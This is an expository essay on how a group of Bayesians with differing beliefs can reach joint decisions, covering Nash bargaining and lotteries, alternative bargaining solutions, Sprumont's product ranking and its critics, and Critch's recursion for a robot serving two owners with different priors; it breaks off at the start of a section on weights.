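Weerahandi and Zidek compare this procedure to a preliminary significance test. The group first checks whether the two opinions are close enough to count as similar knowledge, and tosses a coin only if they aren't. The linear pool of Eva's and Finn's beliefs has the same two humps, but an agent who used it would be indifferent between the humps and could report 0.04, which would be worth nearly 1 to Eva and about 0.01 to Finn.

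### Choosing between two hypotheses

Now suppose that Eva and Finn must decide between two hypotheses, H and K. Each gains 1 if they choose the true one, and nothing if they choose the false one or take no action. If the group chooses H with probability δ, a member who gives H a probability of *p* expects

δp + (1 − δ)(1 − p).

Maximising the product of these values is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms. When the group is certain to choose H (δ = 1), the slope of a member's logarithm is (2p − 1)/p = 1 − (1 − p)/p, which is 1 minus that member's odds on K. The average slope is therefore positive if the members' odds on K average less than 1, and the group then gains nothing from a lottery.

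So the group chooses H outright if the average of the odds on K is at most 1, and it chooses K outright if the average of the odds on H is at most 1. If both averages are above 1, it uses a lottery.

Suppose Eva gives H a probability of 0.9 and Finn gives it 0.4. Their odds on K are 0.11 and 1.5, which average 0.81. This is below 1, so the group chooses H. If Finn's probability falls to 0.3, his odds on K rise to 2.33 and the average rises to 1.22. The odds on H average 4.71. Both averages now exceed 1, so the group needs a lottery. If the lottery picks H with probability δ, the product of Eva's and Finn's expected payoffs is (0.1 + 0.8δ) × (0.7 − 0.4δ), which is largest at δ = 0.8125. Eva then expects 0.75 and Finn 0.375, for a product of 0.281, compared with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if the group chooses H outright.

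An agent who averaged the two beliefs would give H a probability of 0.6 and choose it outright. A group that used the Nash product but ruled out lotteries would also choose H, since the product is 0.27 for H and only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for K. Such a group always chooses the hypothesis that has the higher probability under the geometric pool.

Averages of odds are sensitive to extreme opinions. Suppose nine members of a group of ten give H a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.05. The tenth member's odds on K are 19, which raises the group's average odds on K to 2. The group then chooses K with a probability of about 6 per cent, although the average probability of H is above 0.8.

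### Avoiding the lottery

De Waal, Groenewald and colleagues (1984), in *Multi-Bayesian Estimation Theory*, note that randomised rules, which decide by lot, are generally thought unsatisfactory. But they show that a group may have no good alternative if its members' beliefs or preferences differ enough. Van Eeden and Zidek (2005), in *Multi-Agent Predictors of an Exponential Interevent Time*, call having to randomise "practically objectionable".

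As one remedy, Weerahandi and Zidek suggest that a group facing two hypotheses could keep sampling until one hypothesis passes the test for an outright choice. Evidence that the members interpret in the same way multiplies their average odds on each hypothesis by the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis. Eva and Finn, who give H probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, can choose H outright once the evidence favours it by a factor of 1.22, but they need a factor of 4.71 to choose K. Weerahandi and Zidek did not investigate how well this stopping rule performs.

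For estimates, de Waal and colleagues extended the threshold to groups of any size whose members have the same spread of beliefs and the same tolerance for error. No fixed estimate between the members' centres can be improved on by a lottery if the highest and lowest centres are at most

2√(W + V)

apart, where V is the variance of each member's belief and W measures how tolerant their utilities are of error. Eva and Finn have a V of 1 and a W of almost 0, which gives the threshold of 2. Members whose centres lie between the extremes make no difference to the condition.

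More data bring the centres together but also reduce V. Suppose Eva and Finn observe the unknown mean with normal errors of variance 1. After one observation their centres are 1.5 apart and the limit is 1.41, so they still need a coin toss. After two observations the centres are 1 apart and the limit is 1.15, so they can report the midpoint. A group needs a larger sample if it tolerates less error or if its priors are more widely spread.

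Van Eeden and Zidek studied two statisticians who estimate the average waiting time between events, when the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Their utility depends on the ratio of the estimate to the true average. If that ratio is *r*, the utility is r × exp(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1. In this case, the ratio of the statisticians' preferred estimates determines whether they need a lottery. They don't need one if the larger estimate is at most

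3 + 4/m + √((3 + 4/m)² − 1)

times the smaller. Here *m* grows with the amount of data and prior information. The limit falls as *m* grows, but never below 3 + √8, or about 5.83. Shared data can only bring the ratio of their estimates closer to 1. If one statistician's preferred estimate is five times the other's before they see any data, they therefore know in advance that they will be able to agree without a lottery. This result corrects a threshold that van Eeden and Zidek had published in 1994. They left the case of more than two statisticians open.

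In some cases a lottery makes agreement possible. Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern, in *In Defense of Randomization*, describe two funding agencies, FAPESP and CNPq, that want to test a hypothesis. Both give it a probability of 0.5. They can afford only one of two measurements, and only if both pay. FAPESP thinks the first measurement is 90 per cent reliable and the second is no better than a coin toss. CNPq thinks the reverse. The value of what each agency expects to learn from the first measurement, minus the cost, is 0.26 for FAPESP and −0.1 for CNPq. For the second measurement, the two values are swapped.

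Each agency would veto the other's favourite, so they cannot agree on a fixed choice. A fair coin toss between the measurements is worth 0.08 to each. Both would also accept an unequal lottery that gave each measurement at least about a 27 per cent chance. But they must commit before the toss, because the agency that loses would then rather withdraw. This is less of a problem for Eva and Finn, because even the loser of their toss expects slightly more from the report than from no report.

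### Unequal weights

The symmetric product treats all members alike, even if one of them is an expert. The economist Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that Nash's other conditions, without symmetry, lead to the weighted product, with exponents that add up to 1. Weerahandi and Zidek point out that members who lack confidence in their own judgement could accept a small exponent, or insist on a large one for a colleague they consider an expert.

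The weights can change the decision. When Eva gives H a probability of 0.9 and Finn gives it 0.3, the group uses weighted averages of the odds. It chooses H if Eva's weight is at least 0.6, K if her weight is at most 1/15, and a lottery in between. De Waal and colleagues give an example in which two statisticians estimate a pair of numbers. The first favours (0, 0) and the second favours (1, 1.5). The solution is a lottery when the first has a weight between about 0.06 and 0.65, and a fixed estimate otherwise.

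In Kalai's theorem, the weights are the shares that the members would accept if they could divide one unit of utility among themselves in any way they liked. The theorem provides no method for choosing these shares, but the members could agree on them before making the real decision. However, each weight is an exponent on a member's whole expected gain, so a group that gives an expert's beliefs more weight also gives more weight to the expert's tastes. This makes no difference to Eva and Finn, who both want only the right answer, but it would matter to a group with conflicting interests.

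Weights can also correct for shared information. *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination* (2013) applies the weighted product to teams of sensors. In one case, each sensor's utility is the probability of its reading given the true state. If all exponents are 1, the product is then proportional to the posterior that a Bayesian with a flat prior would reach from independent readings. If two sensors always give the same reading, the product counts that evidence twice, which exponents of one half would correct.

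### Other bargaining solutions

Other solutions divide the gains differently. The table compares them for the case where Eva gives H a probability of 0.9 and Finn gives it 0.3.

| Rule | Probability of choosing H | Worth to Eva | Worth to Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged belief | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Nash | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Equal gains | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

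The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could get. Eva could get at most 0.9 and Finn at most 0.7, and each receives about 65 per cent of their maximum.

Much of the criticism of Nash's solution concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives, his condition that removing options the bargainers would not have chosen makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose Eva and Finn's employer requires them to choose H with a probability of at least 0.8. The Nash solution stays at 0.8125, which is still allowed. But the requirement lowers the most Finn can hope for from 0.7 to 0.38, so the probability of H under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises from 0.61 to 0.89.

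As Nakamura (2025) explains in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, the objection is that removing options can weaken one side's bargaining position, and Nash's condition prevents the outcome from reflecting this. Nakamura also notes that the objection is no longer persuasive if the group already has a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on the bargain. Two scientists who want a fair compromise between their opinions may not care that one of them has lost bargaining power.

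Nakamura then weakened the condition so that it applies only when everyone's best possible utility is the same, both before and after the options are removed. With several standard conditions, the weaker condition yields a family of solutions based on weighted Nash products. These solutions divide each person's utility by the most that person could get, and the weights may vary from option to option. Fixed equal weights give Nash's solution. If each option receives whichever weights make its product smallest, all the weight goes to the person who gets the smallest fraction of their best possible utility, and the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The theorem also covers groups that cannot or will not use lotteries.

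A different objection to the Nash solution is that it can leave a person worse off when the options improve. Suppose Eva and Finn can reach any pair of gains on or below the lines joining (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), with Eva's gain listed first. The Nash solution gives each of them 0.75. New options then raise the upper limit to a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). Finn can now get more than before for every positive gain to Eva, but the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), which leaves him worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both gains to about 0.77.

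The mathematician Guillermo Owen argued that nobody should lose when a group's options expand. Weerahandi and Zidek explain that this requirement is incompatible with Nash's conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker version of Owen's requirement, that one person shouldn't lose when the expansion leaves the other's best possible utility unchanged. Kalai instead dropped the condition that the units of utility don't matter.

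### Comparing one person's gains with another's

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) drops that condition and arrives at solutions that keep the members' gains in a fixed ratio. The simplest makes the gains equal. In the earlier example with 100 chips, it divides the chips 99 to 1, which gives both people the same amount of money. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like Nash's, doesn't depend on the units, so it also splits the chips evenly.

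Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a basic division in bargaining theory. On one view, utilities are numbers that can't be meaningfully compared between people, while on the other they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. De Waal and colleagues see it as an advantage that Nash's solution doesn't require comparing utilities between people, because they know of no satisfactory general way to do so. But when the gains are in dollars, as with the chips, people have an obvious way to compare them.

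Equal gains can also be inefficient when people largely agree. Suppose Eva gives H a probability of 0.9 and Finn gives it 0.6. Choosing H is worth 0.9 to her and 0.6 to him, but the only way to give them equal gains is a fair coin toss between H and K, which is worth 0.5 to each. Kalai avoided this problem by assuming that people can always throw utility away, so Eva could give up 0.3, leaving both with 0.6. Weerahandi and Zidek argue that this assumption often fails in statistical problems, which limits the usefulness of proportional solutions there.

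In experiments, people have departed from Nash's theory mainly by comparing gains. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested his conditions on 30 pairs of subjects. The pairs conformed to symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives but constantly violated the condition on units. Nydegger and Owen suggest this may be because people compare utilities whenever they can. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, got the same results for all three conditions. They also found that a significant fraction of agreements split the money equally even when this left someone with less than they would have had without a deal.

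The condition that theorists have criticised most therefore held up well, while the one that lets Nash's solution avoid comparing utilities did not. Weerahandi and Zidek present their theory as advice, not as a description of behaviour, so this doesn't refute it. But it suggests a group may find the advice hard to accept when its members can easily see who gains more.

### Judging a rule by the whole group

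Weerahandi and Zidek (1983), in *Elements of Multi-Bayesian Decision Theory*, gave another reason to prefer Nash's solution. They compared how well several solutions do when only a subsample of the group takes part, and found that only Nash's remained optimal.

They also treated the group as a sample from a larger population, which makes collecting people's priors part of the experiment. In their earlier paper, they imagined a government statistics office that surveys citizens' priors before designing a study. Suppose each citizen's belief is a bell curve whose centre differs from the truth by an independent random error. The geometric pool of many such beliefs then has its centre close to the truth. If the citizens share a source of error, such as a misleading news report, surveying more of them will not remove that error.

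The statistician Abraham Wald called a decision rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The group version compares members instead of states, so a rule is admissible for the group if it is ex ante Pareto efficient. Van Eeden and Zidek (2012), in *Multiagent estimators of an exponential mean*, used this idea to narrow down the estimates two statisticians need to consider.

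The test can rule out even familiar estimates. Van Eeden (2004), in *Group-Bayes Estimation*, considered a group that estimates an average waiting time from *n* observations with a total of T. Its members want to minimise the squared error. The usual estimate is the sample average, T/n, but every member expects a smaller squared error from T/(n + 1). With four observations, the expected squared error falls from a quarter of the squared true average to a fifth. This holds whatever the true average is, so the members' agreement doesn't depend on their different beliefs and cannot be spurious.

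## Ranking every option by a product of expected utilities

The Nash solution selects one option from a given set and needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if people fail to agree. An agent that makes many decisions for the same people may need a complete ranking of acts, even when nobody can say what that outcome would be. *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) derives such a ranking from products of expected utilities.

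Because of the impossibility theorem, no such ranking can satisfy all of the theorem's conditions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that utilitarian rules weaken either the Pareto principle or the requirement that the group maximise expected utility. Sprumont keeps the Pareto principle even when beliefs differ, because probabilities inferred from choices can reflect more than a forecast. Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed a man who thinks his gravely ill wife will probably die. He may still give her death a low weight because he would not enjoy life without her, and such a weight cannot be mistaken in the way a forecast can.

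### Three research programmes

Sprumont illustrates his rule with research into two diseases. Here is a version with numbers. Gail has disease A, Hugo has disease B, and each cares only about treatment for their own disease. Having no treatment is worth 0, a good one 0.5 and an excellent one 1. A foundation acting for both can fund one of three programmes, and the results may depend on whether a new theory of immunity is right. Gail gives the theory a probability of 0.7, and Hugo gives it 0.4.

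- The focused programme yields an excellent treatment for A in any case, and a good one for B if the theory is right.
- The bold programme yields excellent treatments for both diseases if the theory is right, and none if it is wrong.
- The steady programme yields good treatments for both in any case.

The foundation sets each person's utility for his or her worst outcome to zero, then calculates each person's expected utility for every act from that person's own beliefs. It raises each result to the power of that person's weight and multiplies:

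W(f) = U₁(f)^γ₁ × … × Uₙ(f)^γₙ.

The weights γ₁ to γₙ add up to 1. They may depend on the whole group's beliefs, but not on anyone's tastes. The table uses equal weights, so it ranks options by the plain product of expected utilities.

| Option | Worth to Gail | Worth to Hugo | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bold | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss between focused and steady | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.2625 |

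If everyone prefers one act to another, every factor is larger for the preferred act, and so is the product, whatever the reasons for the agreement. Suppose the foundation could also fund a divided programme, which yields an excellent treatment for A if the theory is right and an excellent one for B if it is wrong. The divided programme is worth 0.7 to Gail and 0.6 to Hugo, so both prefer it to the steady programme, and the product rises from 0.25 to 0.42. Yet no shared probability could make the divided programme worth more than 0.5 to both. The rule also ranks fighting above not fighting for the duellists, by 0.81 to 0.69 on the rescaled utilities used for Brandl's rule. Anyone who thinks spurious unanimity should carry no weight will therefore reject the rule.

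### Why a product?

Sprumont looks for a procedure that ranks acts for any set of possible outcomes and any combination of preferences. He proved that only rules of the form above satisfy these axioms:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one act to another, so does the group, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the group. This excludes Brandl's rule and others that call off the duel.
- Continuity: if an act is at least as good as *g*, and people's expected utilities from it gradually approach their expected utilities from *f*, then *f* is at least as good as *g*. This excludes a group that follows Gail and consults Hugo only when she is indifferent, since the tiniest gain to her would then outweigh any loss to him.
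- Independence of harmless expansions: new possible outcomes don't change the ranking of the old acts, provided that everyone finds each new outcome at least as good as his or her original worst.

The last axiom excludes relative utilitarianism, the sum of rescaled expected utilities that Sprumont has also axiomatised. On that scale, the focused, bold and steady programmes have averages of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Suppose that a full cure for Gail's disease is possible in principle and worth 2.5 times as much to her as an excellent treatment, although none of the three programmes could produce it. Rescaling divides her old utilities by 2.5, which changes the averages to 0.30, 0.34 and 0.35 and reverses their order. The products all shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Sprumont objects to making the ranking depend on the best possible outcome because people can often identify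 the worst outcome, here no treatment, but not the best. He does not consider such a ranking necessarily immoral.

The proof holds everyone's beliefs fixed. For each outcome, suppose we add a copy that everyone finds exactly as good. This expansion is harmless, so the old ranking doesn't change, and by the Pareto axiom the copies rank like the originals. The ranking can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities, measured from their worst outcomes, and not on the names of the outcomes.

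These utilities have a zero but no unit, and the axiom on harmless expansions forbids using each person's best outcome as the unit. Multiplying all of Gail's utilities by a positive number must therefore leave the ranking unchanged. If the group is indifferent to halving Hugo's expected utility and doubling Gail's from one starting point, it must be indifferent to the same exchange from any other. A continuous ranking with this property that never places an option lower when everyone gains must order options by a weighted product of expected utilities. The weights are equal in this example, but if Gail's expected utility had to quadruple to make up for the halving of Hugo's, his weight would be twice hers. Since the argument applies separately to each combination of beliefs, the weights can differ between combinations.

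Sprumont warns that the axiom on harmless expansions is misleadingly similar to Nash's condition on irrelevant alternatives. Nash's product comes from his condition on units. Nash also sets zero utility at the disagreement point, which is the same outcome for everybody, whereas Sprumont sets it at each person's worst outcome, which may differ between Gail and Hugo. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived a product ranking for lotteries with known probabilities, but only for groups that agree on the worst outcome.

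### What the group gives up

The coin toss in the table ranks above both programmes that it chooses between, so the group isn't maximising expected utility.

More precisely, it violates Savage's second axiom, which requires that when two acts have the same result in some states, their ranking doesn't depend on what that result is. Here the group's choice for heads depends on what would happen on tails. If tails leads to the steady programme, the group wants heads to lead to the focused one, because the toss gives a product of 0.2625 and the steady programme alone gives 0.25. If tails leads to the focused programme, the group wants heads to lead to the steady one, because the toss again gives 0.2625 and the focused programme alone gives only 0.20.

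The rule also doesn't give the group ordinary probabilities. When an act gives everybody a good outcome if an event occurs and everybody's worst outcome otherwise, the equal-weight rule in effect ranks events by the product of the members' probabilities. For Gail and Hugo, the product is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for the theory being right and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for its being wrong. The group treats the theory as more likely right than wrong, but the two figures don't add up to 1.

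When tastes conflict, even this ranking of events can reverse depending on the outcomes at stake. In an example from Sprumont, one person gives an event a probability of 1/3 and another gives it 2/3. The group must choose whether to receive a compromise, worth 0.5 to each person, if the event occurs or if it doesn't. If the remaining outcome is the first person's best and the second's worst, the group prefers the compromise when the event occurs, because the product of expected utilities is 5/18 rather than 1/9. If the remaining outcome is the second person's best and the first's worst, the group prefers the compromise when the event doesn't occur. In both cases, it chooses the option that makes the compromise more likely in the eyes of the person who would otherwise get nothing. Inferring the group's belief from these choices would therefore give contradictory answers.

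### Must a group obey the independence axiom?

For lotteries with known probabilities, the counterpart of Savage's second axiom is the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others must not change which of the two is better. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* rejects this axiom (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who derived expected utility from it and other axioms). Its example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who have to decide where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers another city. A coin toss between the two cities gives each of them a chance of living in their favourite, so a couple that cares about fairness has a reason to prefer the toss to settling on either one.

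The economist Peter Diamond used a similar argument against utilitarianism in 1967, and Sprumont applies it to his own rule. A group's preference summarises its members' preferences, and a reason for ranking one act above another may not apply to a similar-looking pair. It is fairer to put the focused programme on heads when tails is steady, but the steady programme on heads when tails is focused. If all members have the same preferences, this conflict does not arise, and the group adopts those preferences and satisfies all of Savage's axioms. The rule also satisfies a weaker version of the second axiom, which allows a change to the common result only if everyone is indifferent to the change.

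Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a group is indifferent between *x* and *y* but strictly prefers a coin toss that gives *x* on heads and *y* on tails. By Savage's second axiom, if this toss is better than *y*, then *x* is better than a toss that gives *y* on heads and *x* on tails. The group therefore prefers the first toss to *x* and *x* to the second toss, so it must prefer the first toss to the second. But everyone agrees that the coin is fair, so every member is indifferent between the tosses, and the Pareto principle requires the group to be indifferent too.

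The main objection to such a group is that it won't carry out its own plans. Suppose the foundation tosses the coin and the coin selects the focused programme. The steady programme still has the higher product, 0.25 against 0.20, so a foundation that consults its ranking again will switch. If it always does this, it will end up with the steady programme whichever way the coin lands, even though it preferred to let the coin decide.

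These reversals can be worse for everyone. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, examines rules that apply a concave function to each person's expected well-being and add up the results, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with lower expected well-being. If the function is the logarithm, the rule ranks options by the product of people's expected well-being. His argument holds for every strictly increasing and strictly concave function, and it applies even when people agree about probabilities.

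This example adapts Gustafsson's case to the foundation. Suppose a coin toss determines which laboratory is free. On heads, the foundation can choose between the steady programme and the focused one. On tails, it can choose between the steady programme and a mirror image of the focused one, worth 0.2 to Gail and 1 to Hugo. The product is 0.25 for the steady programme and 0.20 for either alternative, so the foundation chooses the steady programme whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, Gail and Hugo each expect 0.5 from this policy. Each would expect 0.6 if the foundation planned to reject the steady programme in both cases.

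One reply is that the foundation should choose the best plan at the start and then stick to it. Gustafsson objects that any starting point is arbitrary, since the description of the problem could always include an earlier event. Starting from each agent's own first choice doesn't help, because if one agent chooses after heads and another after tails, both will choose steady. Starting from the beginning of time raises the question of what people who might never have existed could expect at that point. Sticking to a plan also means that the right choice no longer depends only on the consequences of the options still available, which is a large concession for a consequentialist.

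The charge of arbitrariness is weaker against a group of principals than against a general moral theory. Gail and Hugo could treat the day they appointed the foundation as the start, and one agent could make all the choices. But the foundation must then keep to the plan after heads, when Hugo expects 0.2 and the foundation still ranks giving him 0.5 higher. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a good reason to reject the product rule, or at least to use it only for single decisions.

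### Fixing the worst outcome and the weights

The rule's ranking depends on which outcomes count as the worst possible. Suppose someone points out that medical research could leave Gail worse off than no treatment, by as much as an excellent treatment would help her. None of the three programmes carries this risk, but including it moves her zero point down by 1. The programmes are now worth 2, 1.7 and 1.5 to her, and the products become 0.40 for focused, 0.68 for bold and 0.75 for steady, so steady ranks first. The bold programme is now worth only 13 per cent more to Gail than the steady one, down from 40 per cent, but it is still worth 20 per cent less to Hugo. Hugo therefore has an incentive to include outcomes that would be disastrous for Gail, and she has an incentive to exclude them.

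No rule that satisfies the Pareto and continuity axioms and gives weight to more than one person can ignore every added outcome. Sprumont compares this limit to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting. For groups that share a burden and know the best outcome but not the worst, he describes a mirror-image rule that multiplies people's losses from their best outcomes and ranks the smallest product first. The products are 0 for focused, 0.18 for bold and 0.25 for steady, so the focused programme ranks first. Sprumont considers this rule unattractive because it favours inequality, ranking a certain split where one person gets the best outcome and the other the worst above a coin toss to decide who gets which.

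Because the zero point is each person's worst outcome, any act that is certain to give somebody their worst outcome has a product of zero. If Hugo gets no treatment either way, the equal-weight rule is therefore indifferent between a good and an excellent treatment for Gail. The Pareto axiom allows this because it requires a strict preference only when everyone gains.

The axioms do not fix the weights, and they permit a dictatorship in which one person has all the weight. The foundation chooses the steady programme if Gail's weight is below about 0.40, the focused programme if it is above about 0.66, and the bold programme in between. Sprumont also considers requiring that the names of the people and the names of the states make no difference, but this still doesn't imply equal weights. A rule could make each person's weight proportional to the number of people who share his or her belief.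 In a group of three where only two share a belief, those two would get 2/5 each and the third would get 1/5. Sprumont doesn't recommend this rule, and he notes that another could favour eccentric beliefs instead.

An axiom from Kurata and Nakamura would narrow the choice by requiring that beliefs not affect how the group ranks outcomes that are certain. For example, a member's change of mind about immunology shouldn't alter the group's choice between two guaranteed treatments. Under the product rule, the axiom makes the weights the same for all combinations of beliefs, and treating members alike then makes every member's weight equal. The drawback is that the group can no longer give more weight to members whose forecasts it trusts.

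### Adding instead of multiplying

In 2011 the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Robert Nau proved a theorem that leads to a weighted average of the members' own expected utilities. They treated each member's expected utility as an attribute of an option, like its price or size, and imposed an independence condition on the group's preferences over these attributes. They did not assume that the group maximises expected utility or respects the Pareto principle, though a weighted average with positive weights respects that principle. *Foundations for group decision analysis* (2013) obtains the same formula by requiring the group to accept assumptions analogous to those its members accept. The group must then set the weights by comparing the members' utilities and considering each member's importance or power.

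With equal weights, this average puts the focused programme first, even though it is worth only 0.2 to Hugo. The bold programme comes first only if Gail's weight is between 1/3 and 0.40. The average never ranks a toss with agreed odds above both prizes. In the case with two laboratories, the foundation would reject the steady programme both times, which gives Gail and Hugo 0.6 each.

Kurata and Nakamura put a concern for equality back into the average. Their relative fair rules rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, calculate a weighted average for every set of weights in some range, and use the lowest result. If the range contains only one set of weights, the rule is relative utilitarianism. If it contains all possible weights, the result depends only on the person with the lowest expected utility. In the last column of the table, each person's weight can vary between 0.2 and 0.8.

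| Programme | Product | Equal-weight average | Relative fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Bold | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Steady | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each rule ranks a different programme first. The relative fair rule puts the steady programme first because it gives 80 per cent of the weight to whoever expects less. If the weights could vary only between 0.35 and 0.65, the bold programme would come first, as it does under the product rule.

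The equal-weight product satisfies all but one of the axioms that Kurata and Nakamura use to derive their rules. The exception requires that, when people have the same tastes, mixing the same sure outcome into two acts in the same proportion does not change how the acts are ranked. Suppose two such people value one act at 1 and 0.2 and another at 0.5 each. The product ranks the second act higher, by 0.25 to 0.20. If each act is mixed equally with the best outcome, the values become 1 and 0.6 for the first and 0.75 each for the second, and the product ranks the first higher, by 0.60 to 0.56. A relative fair rule keeps the order the same. This difference matters if the group often decides before it knows whether its decision will count.

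*Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty* (Gonzalez and Huynh, 2026) also derives two families of rules from one set of axioms. One family uses the smallest or largest value. The other uses quasi-arithmetic means, which transform each value, average the results and transform the average back. This second family includes the ordinary average, which uses no transformation, and the equal-weight product, which corresponds to a mean of logarithms.

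Gustafsson's objection applies to relative fair rules unless the range contains a single set of weights. With weights between 0.2 and 0.8, the steady programme has a value of 0.50 after either result of the toss, and the alternatives have a value of 0.36. The foundation again chooses the steady programme either way, although the opposite plan was worth 0.60 to both Gail and Hugo before the toss.

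## A robot that divides a cake for two owners

Gail and Hugo's foundation faced only a coin whose odds everyone accepted. An agent that works for its principals for years will also see events to which they gave different probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how the agent must respond to such events if its policy is to be ex ante efficient. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible series of observations. Critch was thinking of powerful AI systems. Two countries that cannot agree on a policy for a shared system may race to build rival ones, leaving each less time to make its own safe.

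In his much smaller example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. It can give one of them the whole cake or each of them half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. The robot's sensor will show the cake as either red or green. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will show red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will show green. Neither cares about the colour, and each knows what the other believes.

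| If red | If green | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 729 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 | 522 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 522 |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Under the policy in the second row, the colour determines who gets the cake. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to an even split, which gives each of them 20. The policy is in effect a bet, and it fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test for improvements because no shared probability of red would make it worth more than 20 to both.

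If disagreement is worth 0 to each of them, this policy is also the Nash solution. When the sensor shows red, giving Alice the whole cake adds 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the sum of their expected utilities. An even split adds 18 + 2 = 20, and giving Bob the whole cake adds 3. The same is true for green with the names swapped. The sum therefore cannot exceed 54, and the product is largest when each gets 27, as they do under this policy.

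### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, with a fixed weight *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. Giving Alice everything is worth 30*r*, an even split is worth 20, and giving Bob everything is worth 30(1 − *r*). The robot gives Alice the cake if *r* is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and splits it evenly if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3. None of these values depends on the cake's colour, so the robot does the same thing whether it sees red or green.

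At *r* = 1/3, the robot is indifferent between an even split and giving Bob everything, and it could use the colour to break the tie. Alice would still never get more than half a cake, so she would expect at most 20. At *r* = 2/3, the same is true of Bob. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one owner expecting less than 27, and any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 leaves both expecting only 20.

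### The Pareto recursion

Critch's general result covers any number of observations and actions. His argument starts from the pairs of expected utilities that the robot can reach, each calculated from that owner's own beliefs. The robot can draw a policy at random before it starts and then stick to it, so these pairs fill a polygon without dents, like Ann and Ben's kite. For any efficient point on its edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the polygon there without cutting into it, and such a line corresponds to a pair of weights. A policy π is therefore efficient only if, for some weights w_A and w_B that add up to 1, it maximises

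w_A · U_A(π) + w_B · U_B(π).

Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum with two positive weights is efficient. If one weight is zero, the policy is efficient only if the robot breaks ties in favour of the owner with zero weight.

For any policy, this sum is also the expected utility of a single decision-maker in an invented problem. Before the robot starts, somebody tosses a coin that lands heads with probability w_A and hides the result. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes, and the robot's payoff is Alice's utility. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob believes, and the payoff is Bob's utility. An efficient policy for the two owners is therefore an optimal policy for this single decision-maker.

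A decision-maker with an optimal plan takes the best action at each step given what has happened so far, a rule known as Bellman's principle of optimality. The robot never sees the coin, but everything it observes is evidence about the coin. Let *h* be the history of what the robot has seen and done, and let p_A(h) be the probability that Alice's prior gave to those observations, given the robot's actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now

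w_A · p_A(h) / [w_A · p_A(h) + w_B · p_B(h)].

The denominator is the same for every action, so it makes no difference to the choice. The robot should therefore choose the action *x* that maximises

w_A · p_A(h) · U_A(x | h) + w_B · p_B(h) · U_B(x | h),

where U_A(x | h) is what Alice expects from *x* after she has updated on *h*. That figure depends on what the robot will do later, so we have to solve the problem backwards from the last step. A policy is efficient only if it satisfies this recursion for some pair of starting weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that essentially the same proof works for more than two principals.

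The robot estimates each action's value to Alice using Alice's beliefs and its value to Bob using Bob's. It also multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the sensor shows red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice everything is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, an even split is worth 20, and giving Bob everything is worth 3, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

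When the owners have the same beliefs, p_A(h) and p_B(h) are equal for every history, so they don't affect the owners' relative weights. The robot then maximises the expected value of w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's formula.

The invented coin also lets the robot's utility vary with the state, which is how the robot avoids the impossibility theorem. A whole cake for Alice is worth 30 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails.

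### Following the weights

The starting weights determine which efficient policy the robot follows. These are the results for a single cake.

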